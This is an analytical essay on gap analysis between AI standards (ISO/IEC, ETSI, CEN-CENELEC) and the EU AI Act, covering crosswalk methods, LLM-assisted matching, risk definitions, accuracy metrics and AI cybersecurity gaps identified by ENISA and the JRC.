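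SKOS, a web standard for organising concepts, offers similar labels: exact, close, broader, narrower and related. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) uses SKOS with SSSOM, a table format that records each link's type and where it came from. Under these labels, a clause that requires a provider to identify safety risks would be narrower than Article 9(2)(a) of the Act, which also covers health and fundamental rights. A clause on risks to the company's own objectives would only be related. A plain crosswalk might list both clauses beside Article 9(2)(a) as if they matched it equally well.

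In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) argues that crosswalks between the Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework hide three differences that better wording cannot remove. The documents have different legal status, govern different things (a system, an organisation or a risk management process) and use different concepts of risk. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system and still sell a credit-scoring model that fails the Act's requirements.

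Some projects also merge the requirements they match. In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) merge 154 obligations (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 62 from the NIST framework and 37 from the Act) into 12 shared controls for AI in transport. They calculate that this would reduce the evidence a company has to produce by 45.9% for systems spread across vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud.

That helps a company preparing for several audits, but a shared control is the wrong unit for finding gaps, because a document can serve as evidence for a control while failing to meet one of the 13 obligations behind it. The analyst would have to check the original obligations, which Butt and colleagues keep linked to each control. They also say their results don't show whether an organisation is ready to comply.

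Another shortcut is to chain together existing mappings between frameworks. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) does this in cybersecurity to link a catalogue of attack techniques to a list of protective tasks, which had no direct mapping between them. The researchers found 183 mappings between frameworks and kept 78, which formed 125 possible paths from attacks to tasks. Because they regard mapping as subjective, they use chaining as only one of several methods and look for links on which the methods agree.

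Chains of partial matches are especially risky in a gap analysis. Suppose standard A covers half of framework B, and B covers half of the Act's requirements. A could cover as much as half of the requirements or none of them, depending on which half of B it covers. The analyst can't tell which from the two crosswalks and has to compare A with the Act directly. Chains are better used to find clauses worth reading.

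Compliance software makes this kind of error more harmful. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) explains that commercial tools let a company use one control or piece of evidence to satisfy obligations in many frameworks. Some also automatically copy answers and files between questions they treat as equivalent. If two questions are wrongly linked, the company can end up with evidence of compliance for a requirement it doesn't meet.

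### Formal vocabularies

An analyst can use a formal vocabulary to break both the law and the standard into small statements and store them as linked data that a program can search. The analyst records who must do what and which defined terms each duty uses, rather than pairing Article 9 with a whole clause.

Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, did this for a draft of the Act and the template that ISO uses for its management system standards. They identified the defined terms and the statements containing "shall" or "shall not", encoded both, linked the requirements to the terms they use, and published the data in a searchable form. The draft Act yielded 118 requirements for providers, linked to 46 defined terms.

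The method can record why a match is only partial. For example, the law might use "shall" where the standard uses "should", or the two documents might define the same term differently. An ordinary coverage score would fall in both cases without showing whether the fix is a stronger verb or a new definition.

The researchers also collected 23 terms that the requirements use but the draft Act does not define, including "risk", "residual risk" and "logs". Two companies could follow the same requirement but interpret such a term differently. Drafters can use the list to see where a standard may need to supply a definition. An analyst who matched only duties could easily miss these gaps.

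An earlier vocabulary, by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, focuses on risk. According to Butt and colleagues, it links the Act's risk requirements to ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and its creators tested it by running queries on a public collection of AI incidents. Such a vocabulary helps people describe risks consistently across many systems, but it doesn't by itself show whether a particular standard meets the Act.

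Formal vocabularies take a lot of work to build, and people still have to judge each match. Hernandez and colleagues checked theirs with a tool that looks for 32 common design faults, such as missing labels or disconnected elements, but a vocabulary can pass this check even if its links between law and standard are wrong. Their list of provisions also omits Article 14, so a search of the data could not find gaps in human oversight. Because they used a draft of the Act, someone would have to repeat much of the extraction for the current text.

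The effort makes most sense for a group that will update the comparison regularly, for example as standards and laws change, because the group can revise the affected entries instead of starting again. For a one-time comparison of one standard with one article, a well-kept spreadsheet is enough.

### Matching by software and language models

Software can speed up the search for matching clauses, but simple text matching performs poorly. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, tested keyword matching against links they had made by hand between security and privacy frameworks, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.30. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1. *AppSec Core* (2026) similarly reports that a human curator's links agreed far better with NIST's published references than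 links based on text similarity did.

Human mappings are also an imperfect standard for comparison. When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own links with NIST's, four matched exactly (57%), and the other three pointed to neighbouring controls in the same family. With only seven links, one different choice would change the result by 14 percentage points. One curator made the mappings in *AppSec Core*, and nobody has measured whether a second person would make the same choices.

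Language models can recognise that two clauses mean the same thing even when they share few words. But the published accuracy figures come from several tasks, and they don't all apply to gap analysis.

One task before matching is to find the requirements in the law. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.78 for an automated system that identifies which clauses of the Act contain requirements, compared with 0.82 for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These results are useful for a first draft, but if the system overlooks a requirement, nobody will look for it in the standard and the gap will never appear in the report. People should therefore check the list before matching.

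*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested whether language models agree with experts about compliance. Ten models read descriptions of AI systems and judged how well these complied with articles of the Act. The lowest agreement with human experts was 0.624 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some models gave higher compliance scores than the experts, even though the instructions were meant to discourage this. In a gap analysis, the same leniency would make partial coverage look complete.

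Butt and colleagues also describe PASTA, a system that uses language models to assess AI systems against five policies. In a study with 12 participants, its results had a rank correlation of at least 0.626 with expert judgements. This means that PASTA and the experts tend to put cases in a similar order, but its assessments could still all be too favourable.

How researchers count a success also matters. *Classifier or Prompt* (2025) studies software that links requirements to provisions of the law. Its success rate includes partial matches, which are answers that contain all the right provisions plus some wrong ones. By that measure, a program that listed every provision for every requirement would succeed every time. The researchers therefore also count the individual links that are right and wrong, and these counts are more useful to someone choosing a tool.

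Repeating a run can reveal unstable answers. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested five models on a task under the EU's rules for batteries. Most gave almost identical results each time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistency fell to 0.77 with moderately vague instructions and returned to 1 with detailed ones. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake in every run.

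None of these studies tests whether a model can judge how fully a clause in an AI standard covers an article of the Act. Until one does, it is more sensible to use models to suggest matches than to assign scores. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues add an automatic check that accepts a suggested link only if both requirements exist, the type of link is allowed, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. This catches invented clauses, but it also limits the results to links that the references support. A new standard under the Act may have no such references.

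People then have to check the model's matches for two kinds of error. The model may overlook a relevant clause, which creates a false gap, so someone should search the standard's full text before reporting any gap. It may also accept a weak match, which hides a real gap. To catch this, the analyst should have the model give a clause number for every match, then read those clauses beside the wording of the law, starting with the most important duties.

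## What the Joint Research Centre found for high-risk AI systems

Besides scoring individual IEEE documents, the JRC studied the whole set of standards that JTC 21 planned to use for high-risk systems. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards only partly covered the Act. It pointed the drafters to other existing standards and proposed additions to the scope of the planned European ones.

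The JRC revisited the subject in an October 2024 brief, after the law was final. JTC 21 now listed 37 activities, but drafting was late. Its experts had found it hard to agree on new projects and their scope. The JRC expected a small group of standards, mostly written in Europe, to contain most of the requirements and refer to other documents where suitable.

### Risks to organisations and risks to people

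The main finding is that the Act and ISO standards define risk differently. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 uses the same definition for AI. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont et al., 2024) points out that this definition has no link to possible harm to individuals. It reports that, for this and other reasons, the 2023 analysis found ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for Article 9.

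An invented example shows how much the definition matters. An employer builds its own tool to sort CVs and so is a provider under the Act. A thousand people apply for 20 jobs, and 200 of them, half women and half men, could do the work well. The tool wrongly rejects 60 of these 200.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly rejected | 45 | 15 |
| Suitable applicants left | 55 | 85 |
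| Expected hires, if the employer picks 20 of those left at random | 7.9 | 12.1 |

The employer still has seven suitable candidates for every job, so the errors barely affect its objective of filling the posts. Suppose that retuning the tool would mean 100 more interviews at €150 each, or €15,000, and that the employer sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing €200,000, an expected loss of €4,000. If its risk criteria (the tests it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable) cover only its own costs, it will leave the tool unchanged. It can reasonably reach this decision while following and documenting every step of an organisational risk process.

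Article 9 requires the employer to consider the risks to applicants first. A suitable woman has a 45% chance of being wrongly rejected, three times that of a suitable man, and she may lose a job and her right to equal treatment. The employer must reduce that risk through design as far as technically feasible. Neither the €15,000 nor the fact that the posts are full excuses the employer from this duty.

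An ISO process would pick up the problem if the organisation had made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but the ISO definition leaves that choice to the organisation. ISO also offers guidance, in ISO/IEC 42005:2025, on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and society. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this guidance as closer in spirit to the Act's concern with fundamental rights than ISO/IEC 42001, though guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

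The mismatch also restricts what JTC 21 can adopt. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the standardisation request accepts international standards only if they are consistent with the Act's definitions and objectives. A national body can't fix the mismatch by publishing the same text under a European number. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 23894 among the documents already adopted in Europe, but the adopted version is still guidance based on the ISO definition.

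### Risk management and quality management

The JRC wants risk management standards to result in documented evidence that the provider has identified and dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks. Tests with suitable metrics and thresholds should show that the provider's measures against these risks work. The JRC doesn't expect a standard to prescribe the measures. For the hiring tool, a standard could require the employer to test whether a change reduces wrongful rejections, without specifying which change to make.

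The JRC recommends using the standards that support other EU product safety laws as a model, because they cover products, not the organisations that use them. They would need additions to cover fundamental rights and the way software develops over its life. In a set of Commission slides, *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, André similarly describes the Act as product safety law with a layer of fundamental rights. The drafters also took up the JRC's comparison. In a proposal for the European risk management standard, available from BSI, the British standards body, they planned to check ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 against Article 9 and write requirements for whatever was missing.

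ISO/IEC 42001 was also the obvious starting point for quality management. The JRC saw useful clauses in it but asked for a standard that focuses on the product and the risks in the Act. It said the standard should cover all of Article 17, including planning, resources, design techniques and a robust system for monitoring products after sale. For example, a company that sells hiring software might have a well-organised management system that tracks customer complaints. That system could miss rejected applicants, whom the Act protects, because they are not the company's customers.

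*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that JTC 21 came to a similar view, confirming in its December 2025 newsletter that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. Other analysts have rated the standard more favourably.

### Data, records and documentation

On data, ETUC reports that Europe has adopted two ISO/IEC documents about bias. One is a technical report on bias in AI systems. The other, TS 12791, covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression (assigning a category or predicting a number), so it would not cover a tool that writes summaries of candidates.

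The JRC found more basic omissions in ISO/IEC's work on data. It wanted providers to choose their data measures in response to the risks they had identified, but the existing documents served broader organisational goals. Having found a risk to women, the employer in the example would have to check whether the training data contained enough women who had done well in similar jobs, not just whether the records were complete and correctly formatted.

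The JRC also asked for criteria for choosing data quality metrics, and for evidence that the chosen metrics suit the system. Standards should specify methods for measuring how representative, correct and complete a dataset is. They should also cover where data come from, since a modern system may draw on many sources and a fault in one can cause unexpected harm.

For record-keeping, the JRC named no existing standard to build on. It accepted that no general standard could list every event each system should log, partly because logs use storage and computing resources. But a standard could set a minimum, such as timestamps, software versions, user actions and decisions, plus some details of the model. The standard should also require a logging plan, with criteria for which events to log and tests that the logging works.

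International work on logging has since advanced. Smith (2026), in *AI regulation, standards and reality*, reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in June 2026, while its European counterpart had reached the enquiry stage. He says the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the work plan contained no standards for technical documentation because the Commission's request has no separate area for it. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, but mostly in general terms. Two earlier studies by members of the same team broke it down, one into 20 items and the other into 50, which gives an idea of how much room for interpretation the text leaves.

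One of those studies compared the Act's requirements with six documentation formats that developers already use. AI Factsheets covered the most overall. The formats generally described datasets well but lacked technical information about complete AI systems, so a provider who used one would still have to write much of the required documentation.

### Transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment

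The JRC was most positive about transparency. It thought a forthcoming ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency information could be a solid foundation if the final version covered risks to individuals and society. New European work could then specify what documents a provider must produce and how to make them complete and understandable. For example, a recruiter who is told only that a tool is "90% accurate" doesn't know which decisions to check, but would know if the instructions also stated that the tool wrongly rejects suitable women three times as often as suitable men.

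For human oversight, the JRC again named no ISO/IEC standard as a basis. The possible measures range from techniques that explain decisions to better user interfaces and staff training, and a standard can't specify in advance which ones suit every system. The JRC wanted clear requirements on how to select, implement and test the measures, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. For example, a hiring tool may have a button for restoring rejected applicants, but the button doesn't help them if recruiters never open the list of rejections. Testing the tool with recruiters would show whether they do.

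Conformity assessment had the best existing material, the general standards written by CASCO, ISO's committee on the subject. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* shows that a European document on AI draws on several of them, including ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, and 17065 for bodies that certify products. ISO/IEC 17065 best fits the Act's focus on products, and the document discusses it for certification of high-risk systems by outside bodies.

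Because this material was available, the JRC thought the new work could be narrow. The work should adapt the procedures to AI and set criteria for the competence of assessors, whether they work for the provider or an outside body.

### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy in the Act is broader than the statistic of the same name. The standardisation request, cited in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Among existing international documents, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, on testing AI systems, calls for developers to justify their metrics by reference to the risks. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, such documents help more with procedure than with deciding what level of performance is acceptable.

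The JRC noted that standards for language and computer vision systems were being developed. It mainly wanted an overarching requirement for any provider to demonstrate that its metrics and thresholds were appropriate.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main international work on robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *Lost in Vagueness*. Part 1, which Europe has adopted as a technical report, gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network is stable but only under restrictive assumptions. Part 3, still in preparation when they wrote, should cover deliberate attacks and distribution shift (differences between the training data and the data a system receives in use).

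The whole series deals with neural networks, so it would be of little use for a credit-scoring system built on decision trees. Tamponi and colleagues also doubt that Part 3 can be specific enough for the many settings in which providers use neural networks. The JRC asked for requirements that apply to all high-risk systems, with criteria for choosing robustness measures and rules on the conditions for testing them. The standards for cybersecurity, the remaining subject of Article 15, also have gaps.

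### Six qualities of a usable standard

The JRC also described six qualities that a harmonised standard should have, whatever its subject:

- It is tailored to the Act, so it gives priority to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- It deals with AI systems and products, from the first idea to monitoring and updates after sale.
- It is prescriptive and clear enough for a provider to know what to do and for an assessor to check it.
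- It applies across sectors and types of system, with additions for particular sectors or technologies where necessary.
- It reflects the state of the art, including high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.
- It fits with the other standards, and together they make clear how the requirements depend on one another and where they conflict.

An analyst can use the list to find faults that a coverage score would miss. A standard might have a clause for every paragraph of Article 15 and still be useless for a system built on a language model. An analyst can check cohesion only by reading several standards together. If the logging standard doesn't require systems to record the events that the human oversight standard relies on, each standard may still look complete on its own.

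A standard can be prescriptive without having many clauses. The JRC warns that a large number of requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open-ended. A small company would then have more to document without a clearer idea of what its product must do.

### Precise requirements for very different systems

Two of these qualities are hard to achieve together, because the more exactly a standard specifies a test, the fewer systems the test will suit. Tamponi and colleagues call the JRC's combination of general and context-sensitive standards "hardly feasible" and illustrate the problem with two published medical systems.

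Both systems used neural networks to find disease in images. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it partly on American images to see whether it worked on a different population.

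If a standard told providers only to test against relevant disturbances, the maker of the X-ray system could run the six attacks, pass, and never find out that the system performed badly in another country. If the standard required both kinds of test, the X-ray maker would have to run both, but so would a provider whose system faces neither problem. A general standard can avoid this by requiring providers to show why their tests match the conditions in which people will use the system. That leaves more to the provider's judgement, and an assessor needs to know the field to challenge that judgement.

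The JRC's own solution is similar. For risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, it accepts that a standard can't prescribe the details for every system, so it asks for precise rules on how to choose the details, test them and document the reasons. A standard can have both qualities if it is prescriptive about the procedure and the evidence.

The European Commission seems to ask for somewhat more in its standardisation request, which calls for detailed technical specifications. Tamponi and colleagues add that standards must offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. Standards for particular domains and uses may also be necessary. They conclude that neither the existing nor the planned robustness standards were likely to meet these requirements.

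Their alternative combines general standards, which would set the principles and terms, with standards for each domain, which would list the likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute. This would help the standards keep up with the technology, since a benchmark can become obsolete within months. But contributions to the repository would be informative only, so following them would not give a presumption of conformity. The domain standards could give one if the Commission cited them, but JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general standards on time. The JRC already allows for sector-specific additions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many are needed and how soon.

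### Gaps that depend on value judgements

A more basic objection is that standards bodies should not fill some of these gaps at all. How accurate a system must be, or how much bias is tolerable, depends on which harms people are willing to accept. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) add that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with such rights.

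Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that a single accuracy figure depends on many value judgements. The developer chooses the metrics, decides how to balance them, selects the data for measuring them and sets the threshold. Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is rare, an app that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well.

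Invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose 10,000 people use an app and 20 of them have melanoma. An app that clears everybody makes 20 mistakes and is 99.8% accurate. Two real detectors might perform as follows:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 300 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 97.0% |
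| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 50% | 95% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 50% | 6% |

Which is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts U times as much, the total harm is:

A: 10U + 10

B: U + 300

B does less harm when 9U is greater than 290, so when U is above about 32. Most people would probably put U far higher, but it cannot be measured. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even assuming such a number exists is a moral position, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

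One reply is that the standards will not make such decisions. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* says the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise expect harmonised standards to support mainly procedural compliance. They think uniform thresholds cannot work, because even among systems that check for melanoma, the right threshold depends on the system's role. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-up has to perform better than the dermatologist, while one that supports a family doctor may not need to.

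This leaves the decision to the provider rather than a standards committee, but the provider has a commercial interest in the answer and no better claim to legitimacy. The Act limits the provider's freedom somewhat, because Annex IV requires the provider to justify its metrics and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people, which lets an authority see the choice and dispute it. But a provider who follows a cited standard also has the presumption of conformity. If the standard contains only a procedure and its Z annex lists the whole accuracy requirement as covered, an authority would have to prove that a carefully documented threshold was too low.

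A stronger reply is that many of the gaps can be closed without choosing U. A standard can require providers to report missed cases and false alarms separately, which would expose detector A and the app that clears everybody. It can require them to state the uncertainty of each result and to ensure that no patient's images appear in both the training and the test data. It can also require separate results for groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as Black women, because their results may be poor even when those for women and for Black people look acceptable. The JRC mostly asked for rules of this kind, on measurement and evidence.

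However, some of the JRC's requests call for value judgements. It wants standards to set the "criteria and priorities" for choosing metrics and thresholds, and a rule that puts avoiding missed cancers ahead of avoiding false alarms is such a judgement, even if a sensible one. Recommending a metric can also involve a value judgement. The F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall, is 0.50 for detector A and 0.11 for detector B. A standard that recommended F1 for this task would favour detector A, which misses half the cancers, and the committee might think it had made a purely technical choice.

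Wider participation would make such choices easier to defend. The JRC points out that the standardisation request calls for measures to bring in small companies and societal stakeholders. But years of committee work are expensive, and a charity with a seat still has less influence than a company that sends a team. The domain standards that Tamponi and colleagues propose might help more, because doctors, patients and medical regulators could debate melanoma specifically.

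The same distinction applies to bias in the hiring tool. JTC 21 can write a rule requiring the employer to measure wrongful rejections separately for women and men. Suppose the employer then improves the tool until it wrongly rejects 20% of suitable women and 15% of suitable men. Authorities and courts will have to decide whether these results are good enough under equality law. If a gap analysis lists only "no threshold for bias", JTC 21 can't tell whether it failed to require the measurement or left a legal question to others.

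## Gaps in cybersecurity standards for AI

Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attack. Many standards already exist for protecting computers, networks and data, so providers have more to build on than they do for human oversight. In March 2023, ENISA examined how many of them work for AI. The JRC and ETSI have taken other approaches to the same article.

### Attacks that ordinary standards do not name

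ENISA groups attacks on AI under the three traditional goals of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ordinary security standards have the same goals but don't list the attacks specific to AI. This gap would matter, for example, in a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the Act.

In a data poisoning attack, a supplier of old emergency call records might label every call from one housing estate as a hoax. A system trained on these records to rank calls then learns to put real emergencies there last. The company that receives the files may check that nobody altered them in transit, but the files will pass because the labels were false before they were sent.

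An attacker can also manipulate the input instead of the data. For example, a caller might play a faint sound that people ignore but that makes the system rank a hoax above a heart attack. The caller hasn't broken into anything, so nothing unusual appears in the access logs.

Someone with permission to query the system can also extract confidential information through ordinary use, without copying a file. They send it many carefully chosen inputs and study the answers, which may reveal how the model works or whether a particular person's call was in the training data.

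In 2023, ENISA compared standards with the draft Act, which listed data poisoning, manipulated inputs and model flaws as AI-specific attacks. The final Article 15(5) adds "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components) and attacks on confidentiality. Reusing the comparison would require adding both to the legal requirements. The standards analysis would need less work, since ENISA's table of attacks already included theft of models and data and tampering with models.

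### A narrow and a broad view of security

For its main analysis, ENISA defined cybersecurity narrowly, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes throughout its life. It then considered a broader definition that also covers features that make a system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and transparency.

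The two are hard to separate in practice. A dispatcher who watches the emergency-call rankings for ordinary mistakes may also be the first to notice an attack. The logs that Article 12 requires contain sensitive information, so they need protection. Logging can also threaten availability. A specification quoted by ETSI warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a fast system, and advises recording enough to make the reasons for a decision clear.

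Which standards count depends on whether one takes the narrow or the broad view. At CEN and CENELEC, JTC 13, the committee for cybersecurity and data protection, deals with the narrow view, and JTC 21 deals with the broad one. JTC 13 had selected the ISO 27000 series on information security, from which ENISA lists 27 entries, five of them amendments or corrections. For AI and data more generally, ENISA lists 33 documents from ISO and IEC, about half of them unpublished at the time, and 21 documents or projects from ETSI.

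These long lists show which documents are relevant, but not how much they cover. Of the 21 ETSI items, 16 are technical reports, which contain no requirements. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, has a tick against all ten areas of the standardisation request, including cybersecurity. Good definitions help people write and apply security requirements, but adopting them does not by itself make a provider's system safer.

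The kind of gap also differs between the two views. On the narrow view, ENISA found too little guidance on applying software security to AI, and weaknesses in metrics, testing and traceability. On the broad view, a major concern was that there might be too many standards. Cybersecurity experts and AI experts could each write their own standards for robustness or explainability, and the two sets could conflict. ENISA thought this would be inefficient and even counterproductive.

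Conformity assessment could have the same problem. Existing standards on trustworthiness lacked methods for assessing it, and different committees might write a separate method for each feature of trustworthiness, even though the features can conflict. If the emergency-call system explains in detail why it ranked a call first, dispatchers can check the ranking more easily, but hoaxers can also learn what to say. Assessors working from separate standards might therefore ask the provider for opposite changes.

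Analysts who take only the narrow view will miss this problem, and a new standard could make it worse. ENISA therefore recommended formal links between the cybersecurity and AI committees.

### How far general standards go

ENISA reasons that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI, with guidance on how to apply them. It considers ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002, on security controls, relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO 9001, on quality management, helps mainly with integrity and availability. For example, managing data quality well makes data poisoning harder.

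Some gaps are mostly due to terminology. Standards on software quality refer to data manipulation, and a developer may not realise that measures against it also work against some forms of poisoning. ENISA suggests explaining this connection in a separate guidance document or in updates to existing standards. This would be much quicker than developing a new set of controls.

Explanation alone will not close other gaps. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, whereas Article 15 applies to systems. The maker of the emergency-call system could be certified to both standards without having tested whether a background sound changes the system's rankings. ENISA recommends analysing each system separately and names two documents that can help: ETSI TS 102 165-1, a method for analysing threats and vulnerabilities, and ISO/IEC 15408-1, on evaluating the security of IT products.

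Machine learning models are also harder to test than other software. They accept a vast range of inputs, a small change in an input can greatly change the output, and even the developers may not understand why. The usual software quality checks work less well when nobody can inspect the model to find the reason. ENISA concluded that existing standards did not fully reflect these features, especially in their metrics and test procedures.

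One way to use metrics is to watch for a sudden fall in performance. Suppose the emergency-call system normally recognises 95% of 10,000 urgent calls a month, and staff investigate if the figure drops below 93%. An attack that hides 1,000 urgent calls at random would reduce it to 85.5%, but one that hides all 20 monthly urgent calls from a single address would reduce it only to 94.8%, which is too small a drop to trigger an investigation. ENISA acknowledges that such a check works better against massive attacks than against specific ones. The check also works only if someone later establishes which calls were urgent. A standard that required only this monitoring would not protect the people at that address.

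Traceability means being able to follow data and AI components back to their sources through every change. A provider needs it to find out which supplier sent false labels and which versions of the model were trained on them. ENISA's report is inconsistent about whether standards already cover traceability. Its summary lists traceability among the subjects that existing standards seem not to address. Its conclusions describe traceability as covered well by various standards or drafts, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the 5259 series on data quality, but largely unaddressed in practice. If the conclusions are right, companies need help applying the existing documents, and another standard would do little.

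Finally, researchers had not settled some questions well enough to support a full standard. They were still very actively studying poisoning and manipulated inputs, and they often tested defences in ways that made the results hard to compare. Systems that keep learning in use are especially difficult because their provider would have to check new data, reassess the risks and validate the system continuously, and perhaps have it certified again. ENISA considered this feasible in concept but still a subject for research.

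### Who can assess an AI system's security

Even with a good standard, an assessor must be able to tell whether a provider has met it. An assessor who knows networks but not machine learning might check the emergency-call system's passwords and backups but not where the training labels came from. ENISA found no standard that both adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence needed to audit, test or certify AI systems. It warned that assessors without the right skills could make bad assessments and even distort the market. ISO/IEC was preparing a project on auditors of AI management systems, but ENISA couldn't tell whether it would be enough. Auditing a management system also takes different skills from testing a model.

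One of the eight recommendations therefore asks for standards on the competence and tools of assessors. The others ask for:

- shared terms, including a classification of attacks on AI
- technical guidance on applying software security standards to AI
- standards that reflect how machine learning works, with metrics, tests and traceability
- links between the cybersecurity and AI committees
- analysis of each system, with standards for particular sectors where needed
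- research funding and better benchmarks where the technology is immature
- consistency between the Act and other EU laws on cybersecurity.

The recommendations are sensible but hard to turn into a work plan because ENISA gave no coverage scores and did not rank the gaps by importance. It noted that the importance of some gaps would depend on how the EU organised conformity assessment. For example, if providers assess their own systems, the lack of a competence standard affects their staff as much as outside bodies.

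### Article 15 applies to the whole system

The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, also from 2023, is mainly a high-level analysis of Article 15 as the Commission proposed it, with guiding principles for complying, rather than a survey of standards. Its main point for a gap analysis is that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A model is an essential component of a system, but it isn't a system on its own.

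A standard might therefore cover part of Article 15 without improving the model at all, by requiring safeguards around it. Suppose nobody knows how to make the model that ranks emergency calls fully resistant to manipulated sound. The provider could still limit what the model decides, compare its ranking with a simple list of danger words, and have a dispatcher confirm any call that it ranks as a hoax. A robustness test of the model, by contrast, shows little about the security of the rest of the system, where an attacker might change the rankings in an unprotected database. ENISA also notes that ordinary cyberattacks can do even more damage than those specific to AI.

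ENISA points out that adding components to an AI system changes its cybersecurity risks. It gives the example of a self-driving car that switches itself off when a supervising system detects abnormal conditions. This can bring new risks, since an attacker who can't control the car might learn to trigger the shutdown. So an analyst should look for a requirement to assess the combined system, as well as requirements for each part.

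Standards can't settle every question about Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article and in the corresponding duties for general-purpose models in Article 55. For example, the law requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without specifying what that level is, so an analyst can't determine whether a standard meets it.

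### ETSI's assessment of its own programme

ETSI's technical report TR 104 065, published in May 2025, compares the final Act with ETSI's own work. ETSI first searched the Act for "shall" and found 888 instances. It set most of them aside because they give duties to governments or EU bodies, and it calls this filtering "crude". It then made two main mappings. The first goes through the Act article by article and lists ETSI documents that might help. The second goes through ETSI's security documents and lists the articles they apply to.

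The first mapping has a very thin entry for Article 15. It describes metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest" and cites only TS 104 224, a specification on transparency and explaining decisions. The second mapping includes TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI that ETSI developed from a UK code of practice. ETSI links seven of the specification's 13 principles to Article 15, including those on secure design, infrastructure, the supply chain, testing and monitoring.

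On its own, the first mapping makes it look as if ETSI had almost nothing on security under Article 15, while the second could make it look as if ETSI had covered the article well. The second is more useful for finding relevant text but, like any crosswalk, it doesn't show how much of the article each principle covers. ETSI warns that following a mapped document does not give complete assurance of meeting the Act's intent.

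Some of the links ETSI draws between its reports and the Act are very loose. ETSI lists eight reports as applicable to "All" of the Act, including one on deepfakes and one on the role of hardware in AI security. Beside the hardware report, ETSI notes that the Act has no specific requirements for hardware. The report therefore can't help a provider meet such a requirement, though it may well help them build a more secure system.

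ETSI was assessing itself, so it knew the documents well, including unfinished ones. Everything it publishes is free, so readers can check the matches. It also openly acknowledges several weaknesses, such as the early state of metrics. But a standards body has an interest in showing that its work is relevant. ETSI says it has technical activity in all 12 of the AI subjects it listed in an earlier white paper, and "activity" can mean anything from an early project to a finished set of requirements.

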